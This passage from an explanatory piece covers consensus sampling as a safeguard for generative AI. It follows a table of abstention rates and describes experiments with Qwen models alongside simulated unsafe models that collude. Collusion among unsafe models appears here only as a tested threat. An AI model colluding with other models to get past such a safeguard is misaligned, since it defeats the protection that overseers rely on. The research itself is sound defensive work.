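| 2 | 23% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 13% |
| 4 | 0% | 6% |

The predictions follow because the two ordinary sources use the same distribution and the third gives their images probability zero, so each round succeeds half the time. These conditions are ideal for the rule, and Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check. They warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. The overlap can shrink exponentially as answers get longer, but it should be larger for yes-or-no decisions and other tightly specified outputs.

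Abstention was much more common in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), which tested consensus sampling on output distributions built from small Qwen language models, together with simulated unsafe models. The algorithm abstained in 72% of cases when safe models were in the majority, and in 83% when the unsafe ones colluded. The paper also proposes a variant that always gives an answer. Its risk bound has an extra term for cases where every round fails, and this term is small only if the models overlap enough to make such failures rare. When they hardly overlap, the variant has to answer without the agreement that made the original algorithm safe.
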